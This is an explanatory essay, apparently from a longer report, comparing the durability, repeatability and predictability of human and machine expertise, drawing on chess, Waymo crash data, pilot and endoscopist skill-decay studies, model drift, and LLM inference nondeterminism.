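Suppose that a machine still makes some mistakes that a person could catch. It does not follow that the person should have the power to overrule it. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its correct decisions that the person spoils. The error rate after the person's review is then

e − ce + s(1 − e)

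so the review reduces errors only if ce is larger than s(1 − e).

Suppose a person corrects 80 percent of a machine's errors and spoils 2 percent of its correct decisions. If the machine errs in 10 cases out of 100, the person removes 8 errors and adds 1.8, which leaves 3.8. If a better machine errs in only 1 case out of 100, the same person removes 0.8 of an error and adds almost 2, so the total rises from 1 to about 2.2. The person is as skilled as before, but the better machine makes too few errors for the person's corrections to outweigh the decisions they spoil.

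This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but preventing one death in a vehicle may justify many unnecessary stops. It also assumes that the person spoils correct decisions at a fixed rate. Someone who intervenes only in a few easily recognised situations could bring that rate close to zero.

Freestyle chess is the usual example of human help losing its value. Players may consult any computer programs, and a team of a person and programs is called a "centaur". The largest series consisted of eight online tournaments between 2005 and 2008. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from these tournaments with about as many by programs playing alone in the same years. It uses Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, to check how often players chose the program's top-ranked move and to estimate how much worse their other moves were.

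The freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for agreement with Stockfish, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for keeping errors small, so they were at least competitive with the best programs of their time. The comparison cannot isolate what the people contributed, because a team could consult several programs and play the best suggestion. It also measures the quality of moves, not the results of matches between teams and programs.

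According to *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, people who played alongside chess programs usually contributed little chess judgement. They mostly decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed, and for years even this made no sense because the programs had become so strong. Choosing between programs is useful again because the leading ones work on different principles, but another program now makes the choice.

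There seems to be no series of matches between human-program teams and programs alone that would show when humans stopped contributing. Their contribution was plausibly still worth something in 2008 and very little by the early 2020s. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days for each move, recent finals have consisted almost entirely of draws. This would happen if the players add almost nothing, but also if perfect play by both sides always leads to a draw. In any case, chess suits the replacement argument unusually well, because its rules are complete, both sides see the whole board and nothing outside the game affects the right move.

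### Waymo's crash record

Driving has none of those advantages, so success there would be much stronger evidence for replacement. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and regularly publishes a comparison of their crashes with those of human drivers. The latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

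The company's researchers use police crash records and mileage figures for passenger vehicles in the same areas to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human figure for crashes with any injury, because about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. They count all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

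| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These figures imply about 183 injury crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If the benchmark is exact and crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79 to 85 percent. For serious injuries, the figures imply 3 crashes against an expected 58, and the interval is roughly 85 to 99 percent. Any error in the benchmark would add to this uncertainty.

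The size of the gap depends on the type of crash. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo gives these numbers:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
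| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash, following an earlier one | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. They include crashes in which another driver hits the Waymo from behind, which better driving software can only partly prevent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, also found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

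The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crash reports from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

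In the IIHS study, Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers, close to the company's own figure. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human one. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies, because only Waymo publishes driverless mileage. Waymo's record is therefore not evidence that driverless cars in general are safer.

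### Limits of the crash comparison

For a debate about expertise, the main weakness of the crash figures is the human benchmark. It covers everyone who drives in those areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it describes average rather than expert driving. In other research, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. But nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so there is no crash rate for them. Waymo says that suitable public data on taxi drivers do not exist either. Its cars may well be safer than a careful professional driver, but the crash figures do not show whether they are.

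Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) point out that the benchmark also includes old cars, and they think the gap mainly reflects automatic emergency braking. Insurance data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts a study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, in which Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the latest generation of cars, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent. The study was not independent, since Waymo helped carry it out.

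The comparison is also limited to ordinary streets in five areas that get little or no snow, and it does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo chooses where its cars operate and can keep them away from places they would handle badly, whereas a person who has to get to work in a snowstorm often cannot avoid driving in it.

Fatal crashes are too rare to compare separately. A little over one person dies per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads, so 271 million miles of average human driving would result in only three or four deaths. Waymo instead ran simulations based on real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistically the simulations represent other road users' reactions.

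Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates consider the crash data incomplete. Infobae cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that published totals can understate unusual cases and traffic jams. Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars were unable to handle many of the difficult situations that people handle. This inference is reasonable when failure leads to a collision, but a car can also fail by stopping and blocking the street. The cars can also request information from remote staff in unusual scenes, so the record is that of a machine with some human support.

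### Where the two views part

A person can accept these figures and still think human and machine expertise are complements, because a car that is safer than the average driver might be even safer with the right human help. The two sides disagree on seven points.

| Point | Replacement view | Complementary view |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting | A program does not forget, and engineers can update it | A program goes out of date as the world changes, while people keep learning at work |
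| Repeating | Consistent answers make machines more reliable | A machine repeats its errors too, and people may not see them coming |
| Adapting | After enough real and simulated experience, few situations are new | Some situations will always be new, and people can improvise |
| Knowing the world | Learning from broad data gives machines enough world context | People know things about the present situation that the machine cannot sense |
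| Transferring | Every copy can have what one machine has learned | Every copy has the same faults, and people carry their skill into new settings more easily |
| Combining | Human intervention adds more errors than it removes | People and machines make different errors and can correct each other's |
| Doing the remaining work | People lose the practice and attention they need | Good design and training can keep people able to do it |

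The last two points matter most for the choice between complements and substitutes, since different strengths alone do not settle it. On the last point, advocates of replacement can use an argument from critics of automation. Bainbridge and others warned that people lose their skills when machines do most of the work, and wanted designers to prevent this. If designers cannot, the warning becomes a reason to remove the person altogether, provided that the machine can reach a safe state by itself.

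## How long expertise lasts without practice or updating

Those who warn that automation will leave people unable to do their share assume that unused skills fade, while those who argue for replacing people assume that a machine's skills do not. Researchers have measured losses in both people and machines. People lose some skills within weeks and keep others for years. Some machines go out of date gradually, and others fail abruptly.

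### Forgetting in people

Skill decay is the loss of trained skills or knowledge after a period without use. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, took a test, stopped practising and later took the test again. For each result they calculated an effect size:

d = (average score after the break − average score straight after training) / standard deviation

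An effect of −1 means the average score fell by one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after the break would rank about 16th from the bottom among 100 freshly trained people.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
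| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Arthur and colleagues concluded that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice, but the averages do not fall steadily. The studies behind each average used different tasks, and half of the results concern breaks of a week or less. For breaks of more than a year, the article reports an effect size of −1.4. This is better read as meaning that about 92 percent of freshly trained people would outscore the average person who had gone that long without practice. The article explains it as performance at less than 92 percent of the earlier level, which makes the loss sound mild, but an effect size does not measure the percentage of performance retained.

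Performance declined more on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than on physical tasks (average effects of −1.15 and −0.75). Accuracy declined much more than speed (−1.00 and −0.32), so people returning after a break may work almost as fast as before but make more mistakes.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) analyzes 1,344 effects from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. It estimates that people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without use, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. The loss may be smaller for training that resembles real work. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 effects, reports an average effect of only −0.38 and no clear linear relation between decay and the length of the break.

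These figures mostly describe people who had recently learned a task, and 88 percent of the results that Arthur's team analysed came from laboratories. Experts have kept practising long after first getting a task right, which psychologists call overlearning. Earlier reviewers considered overlearning the most important protection against forgetting, but only 30 of the 178 results included any information on it, too few to show whether this is true.

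### Flying by hand and thinking ahead

Airline pilots rarely go months without flying, but automation gives them little practice in some parts of the job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while switching off parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly on basic instruments, but only two still practised, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) switched off.

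The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During an arrival on basic instruments, they left the assigned course in 1 of 48 cases and strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 5 of 48. They were rustier in the missed approach, the busy climb that follows an abandoned landing. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases.

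The thinking skills needed for hand-flying had lasted less well. When they flew without the computer that normally follows the route, 15 of the 16 pilots could still tune the older radio equipment. But seven misjudged where to abandon the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

The researchers also made instruments fail after disabling the system that would have warned the pilots. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, a fault like the one on Air France flight 447, 15 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such failures in their airline's training did no better,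 perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar ones.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues think pilots may preserve these skills by actively following what the computer does. But they studied only 16 volunteers and had no earlier test scores, so they could not show how much skill each pilot had lost or whether automation caused the loss.

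The result is still a problem for the complementary view. Cummings would give hand-flying to the machine and leave people diagnosis and planning, the skills that seem to fade when the machine does most of the work.

### Doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the software was on, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the doctors began using it regularly.

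Before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the software on, they found at least one in 25.3 percent of 734 examinations. The software seemed to help in the later period, but the doctors did no better with it than they had without it a few months earlier.

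The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about three months each, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different patients, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The fall was largest at the centres with the highest initial rates, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

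Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation as another possible cause. The review found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

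Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors had about 28 years of experience on average, and they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the software made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. An adenoma missed through inattention is as dangerous to the patient as one missed through lack of skill, but doctors may recover their attention much faster than lost skill.

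A Norwegian trial supports this more hopeful reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using detection software. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
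|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the increase among less experienced doctors while they were using the software. Neither group was clearly better or worse after the software was removed, but for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp.

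The two studies do not contradict each other. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection rates did not decline over three years. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that result reassuring, but the doctors may also have improved by gaining experience during that time.

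### Skills that people never acquire

Someone who learns with AI help may never develop the skill. In a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chat assistant scored 48 percent higher in practice than students without AI, but 17 percent lower in a later exam that everyone took without it. Another version, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers, raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

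*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect among adults. The study randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Both experiments tested people soon after a short period of learning, so they provide little evidence about years of training in a cockpit or hospital.

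In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that, by contrast, doctors who trained with AI later performed better at colonoscopy. But they looked back at the records of only six doctors and did not assign the training at random. Detection software also differs from a chat assistant because it shows trainees where to look while they still carry out the examination.

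Employers may stop giving beginners the work from which they learn, and this may be a larger danger than the fading of existing skills. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, argue that AI may remove the entry-level jobs in which people develop the judgement they need to supervise it. Refresher training cannot solve this problem because it restores only skills that people have already learned.

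### Why a stored model goes out of date

A trained model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not fade. How often the model is right, however, also depends on the cases it meets. If those cases fall into several kinds,

accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ

where p is the share of cases of each kind and a is the model's accuracy on that kind. The world can change both.

A diagnostic model's overall accuracy can change when its mix of patients changes, even if its accuracy for each group stays the same. Suppose a model is right for 95 percent of younger patients and 80 percent of older ones. Its overall accuracy is 92 percent if one patient in five is older, but 86 percent if three in five are. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a real case. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used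 program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the program was raising false alarms.

New equipment can change accuracy on every kind of case. Suppose a program flags any spot brighter than 60 on a scan. On the old scanner, tumours average 70 and harmless spots 50, both with a standard deviation of 10, so the program catches about 84 percent of tumours and wrongly flags 16 percent of harmless spots. If a new scanner makes every image 10 units darker, the program catches only 50 percent of tumours. It also wrongly flags only about 2 percent of harmless spots, so its users may think it has improved.

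In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, De Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI program on past mammograms from a British screening service. After a software upgrade to the X-ray equipment, the program would have recalled about three times as many women for further tests as before, although nobody had changed the program.

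The correct way to drive can change over time. When Wales lowered its default speed limit in built-up areas from 30 to 20 miles per hour in September 2023, any car relying on the old default would have driven too fast on streets where its speed had been legal the day before. Moving a system to a new place can cause the same problems all at once, but that is a question of how well it generalises.

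In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how common such ageing is. They trained four standard types of model on data from health care, transport, finance and weather, then tested them at increasing intervals after training. Performance declined in 91 percent of cases. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. These were fairly simple prediction models, so the figure does not show how many of today's AI systems are declining.

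More recent work confirms that the problem affects hospital data. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025), Subasri and colleagues used records from seven Toronto hospitals to test a model that predicts inpatient deaths. They found harmful shifts linked to changes in patients, laboratory tests and routes of admission. Updating the model whenever they detected a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic. However, they tested it on past records, not in live use.

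Waymo's crash record covers 271 million miles driven by successive software versions maintained by engineers. It therefore shows that a driving system can remain safe with constant maintenance, but not how long its expertise would last without updates.

### Losing a model that still works

An organisation can also lose a machine's expertise because the supplier withdraws it. Many organisations use a model that runs on the supplier's computers and have no copy of their own, so the supplier can alter the model or stop offering it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. It has also promised to keep the parameters of the models it has released, so a retired model would still exist as a file, but customers could no longer use it.

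A supplier can replace a model with one that has the same name but behaves differently. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent. Both versions are now obsolete, but the problem applies to any model that a supplier can change. Customers can often request a fixed version, which prevents unannounced changes until the supplier retires it.

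A better model can still bring new dangers. Suppose the old model made 50 errors on 1,000 test cases and the new one makes 30. If the old model got 20 of those 30 cases right, users will face 20 errors they have not learned to expect. A hospital that tested the old model and found it accurate and safe enough for its purpose cannot assume the same of the new one.

### Practice, retraining and renewed tests

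| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing loss | Recent experience and regular practice without automation | Updates that keep up with changes in the world |
| Finding loss | Tests in a simulator or on unassisted work | Monitoring of inputs, outputs and results |
| Repairing loss | Refresher training | Retraining or a new decision threshold |
| Confirming the repair | A new test of the person | Renewed validation of the whole system |

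Aviation regulators have long required pilots to have recent flying experience. When Casner and colleagues were writing, American pilots carrying no passengers could legally fly by sight after almost two years without flying. The limit for flying on instruments, which demands more thought, was six months. But these rules don't track which particular skills a pilot has used while flying. The pilots in the simulator study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, yet most made navigation errors when the computer was off.

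Refresher training therefore has to include the tasks that automation normally performs. If people lose half their gain in accuracy in about 6.5 months, an annual course comes late for a skill they never use between courses. Casner and colleagues suggest more frequent practice in navigation and in diagnosing failures, possibly on ordinary computers. They also suggest that pilots monitor the automation more actively, but they doubt that people can stay attentive to a system that rarely fails.

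To monitor a machine's expertise, a hospital can start by checking whether its patients or images have come to differ from those in the training data. This check gives an early warning, but not every change harms the program's performance. To measure accuracy, the hospital needs the correct answers, and a cancer that the program missed may not be discovered for years. The program's warnings also affect the outcomes used to judge it. If doctors successfully treat a patient after a warning of sepsis, the warning may look like a false alarm in the records.

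A neural network retrained only on new examples may get worse at older tasks, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Engineers can reduce the risk by mixing old examples with the new ones and testing the network on both. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed guidance that lets makers of medical AI get planned updates authorised in advance if they specify the changes and how they will test them. In 2025, it asked the public for practical ways to measure how such devices perform in real use.

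### Which loss is easier to notice

If someone looks for it, a person's forgetting is easier to notice than a model becoming outdated. An examiner can turn off the automation and repeat an old test, and a pilot who has forgotten how to navigate will do worse than before. An unchanged model will normally get the same score on its old test however much the world has changed, so finding out whether it is outdated requires new cases with known answers.

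In everyday work, however, automation can completely hide a person's loss of skill. As long as the navigation computer works, nobody sees that the pilot can no longer navigate without it. Small losses are also hard to measure in one person. If a doctor finds adenomas in 28 percent of 100 examinations over some period, the standard error of that rate is about 4.5 percentage points. The difference between two such periods has a standard error of more than 6 points, as large as the fall in the Polish study, so the researchers had to pool 19 doctors.

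A decline in performance is easier to detect in machines than in people, because a company can pool the results from every copy of the same software. A rise in collisions that would take years to show up in one driver's record can show up within weeks across a fleet of driverless cars. Pooling helps much less when errors stay hidden, as with the program that missed half of the tumours and raised fewer false alarms.

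## Repeatability and predictability

Even an expert whose skills have not faded may judge the same case differently on different days. Computer programs are usually repeatable, which is one of the oldest arguments for using them, but a repeatable program can still be hard to predict.

### Same case, similar case, foreseeable failure

Repeatability and predictability both differ from stability, which means giving similar answers to similar cases. A program that finds tumours in scans is stable if, for example, its answer stays the same when a patient lies slightly further to the left.

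A tester can check repeatability by running the program on the same scan twice, and stability by altering the scan slightly and running it again. Predictability requires a separate experiment, in which people who know the program try to forecast its mistakes.

All three properties are separate from accuracy. A program that calls every scan healthy is perfectly repeatable, stable and predictable, but it is useless. If a program fails only on images from one old scanner, the hospital can send those images to a doctor, but if it makes the same number of errors on scans that look ordinary, the hospital can't tell which ones to send.

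### Bias and noise

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist explained to Nesterak that error has two components, bias (the average error) and noise (the variability of the errors). Kahneman had studied bias all his life, but became interested in noise when he saw how much insurance underwriters differed in judging the same thing.

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference with teams shooting at a target. If one team's shots all land close together but off target, an observer would bet on the next shot landing there too. A consistent bias therefore makes errors predictable.

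Each error can be written as b + n, where b is the bias and n is the remainder, which averages zero. Its square is b² + 2bn + n². The middle term also averages zero, which leaves

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the errors.

Suppose a person and a machine each estimate the distance to an obstacle. The person's estimates are 2 metres too high on average, with a standard deviation of 6 metres, so the mean squared error is 4 + 36 = 40. The machine's estimates are always 5 metres too high, so its mean squared error is 25. The machine has the lower total error even though its bias is more than twice as large. Engineers who discover the bias can remove the error by subtracting 5 metres from every estimate. A fixed correction can't remove the person's noise, although averaging several people's estimates reduces it.

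The machine in this example makes the same error in every case, but repeatability requires only that a machine always give the same answer to the same case. Suppose another repeatable machine's estimates are 9 metres too high in rain and 1 metre too high in dry weather, and it rains half the time. Its bias is still 5 metres, but each error is 4 metres above or below that average, so its mean squared error is 25 + 16 = 41, slightly worse than the person's.

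Engineers who know that the error depends on rain can correct for it. If the error depends on some combination of pixels that nobody has identified, it will look random to the machine's users even though it is perfectly repeatable. The formula also treats errors in both directions alike, but overestimating the distance to an obstacle is usually more dangerous than underestimating it.

### Fingerprint examiners judging the same prints twice

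Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene with a print from a known person. They decide that the two came from the same finger, that they did not, or that the evidence is inconclusive. For *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners about seven months after their first test. Each examiner received 25 pairs of prints from the first test without being told that they were repeats.

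The examiners repeated 89 percent of their correct matches and 91 percent of their correct exclusions. Most of the changed decisions moved to or from "inconclusive", so the examiners were mainly inconsistent about whether they had enough evidence. They were much less consistent on pairs that they themselves had rated as difficult:

| Examiner's rating of the pair | Match repeated by the same examiner | Match reached by another examiner | Exclusion repeated by the same examiner | Exclusion reached by another examiner |
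|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, easy or medium | 92% | 85% | 88% | 77% |
| Difficult or very difficult | 69% | 55% | 70% | 50% |

The long interval between tests explains little of the examiners' inconsistency. When examiners saw the same crime-scene print twice within days, they made the same judgment about whether it was good enough for a match in 92 percent of cases. After seven months, they did so in 90 percent.

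The examiners also often failed to repeat their errors. They had wrongly excluded the correct finger in 226 of the retested pairs, and they repeated the error in only 30 percent of those pairs. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made the same error in 19 percent. None of the false matches recurred, but only four were retested.

Human inconsistency therefore has one advantage, because a second look catches many errors, whereas a perfectly repeatable program would repeat its errors if run again on the same prints. But a second look helps only if someone resolves the disagreement between the two decisions. The examiners also made new errors on the second test, and their overall rate of wrong exclusions did not change significantly.

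The researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs and left out the checks by colleagues that laboratories use, so these rates do not carry over directly to casework. Still, the examiners' ratings show that people can sometimes tell which of their own judgements are unreliable, although a pair's rated difficulty did not predict whether an examiner would repeat a wrong exclusion.

### A formula that beats the judge it copies

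If inconsistency makes experts less accurate, applying an expert's own method consistently should improve the results. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists. They had used 861 patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality test to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted their ratings from the scores, without using the correct diagnoses.

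Of the 29 formulas, 86 percent matched the correct diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72 percent were still more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

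The difference in correlation between formula and psychologist is

G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well the psychologist's formula predicts that psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and C is the correlation between their errors. The term before the minus sign is the gain from applying the psychologist's method consistently, and the term after it is the loss from discarding any valid reasoning that a linear formula cannot capture.

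For the average psychologist, the gain was 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.072, and the loss was 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.046. The net improvement was small, just under 0.03, and the gain may come from removing bad non-linear reasoning as well as noise.

Another result supports the explanation that noise was the main problem. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the individual inconsistency, so the formula had little left to remove. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* also includes formulas derived from a judge's own predictions among the crude formulas that outperform clinical intuition.

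Goldberg's finding supports replacing the expert with the formula when a judgement is made, but the formula's content still comes from the expert. The formula also keeps the expert's bias. If a psychologist gives too much weight to one scale, the formula will too, and more consistently.

### Why software repeats exactly and language models may not

A conventional program is repeatable because the same instructions, carried out on the same data, give the same result at every step. But engineers can accidentally lose this property when parts of a program run at the same time, because the outcome may then depend on which part finishes first. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) cites a NASA study that found potential conflicts of this kind in software controlling a vehicle's acceleration and called the software "untestable".

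Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can make the software always pick the most probable token by setting a number called the temperature to zero. The same question should then always get the same answer, but the answers often differ.

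The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the sum rounds to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, rejects many engineers' explanation that the order varied because graphics chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable sequence. A graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result each time, and running a language model normally involves no step whose result depends on which calculation finishes first.

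The order of additions changes because a server processes requests from several users in one batch. The chip's routines split long sums differently depending on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. Other people's requests can therefore change the rounding in the calculations behind a user's answer. This usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is more probable. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text may then differ too.

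Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large language model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The company then rewrote the three operations that involve long sums so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. After this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix and 26 seconds without it, though the company had put little effort into making it faster. Other developers soon adopted the approach, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how they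 built on it in SGLang, a program for running language models.

A supplier can choose to make a language model's output repeatable, with some loss of speed. The variation between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" was harmless because both are true. It would matter more if the two nearly tied tokens were "brake" and "continue".

### Repeatable answers that nobody can foresee

Even a repeatable system may respond differently to two inputs that look the same to a person. Suppose a simplified vision program multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every other pixel by 0.01 adds 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10 to the total. If the total was −5, it becomes 5 and the program now reports a stop sign, although no pixel has changed enough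 for a person to notice.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.1. A program may therefore withstand ordinary camera noise and still be easy to fool on purpose, as with the taped stop sign that Cummings described. But a random change can alter the answer if the total is already close to zero, and users cannot tell from the image whether it is.

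Rueß and Burton call a neural network resilient around an input x if every input within a small distance ε of x produces the same or a similar output. A useful classifier must give different answers to different images, so its answer cannot stay the same within ε of every possible image. Engineers try to keep the boundaries where the answer changes away from the images the system will receive, which is difficult when they cannot list those images.

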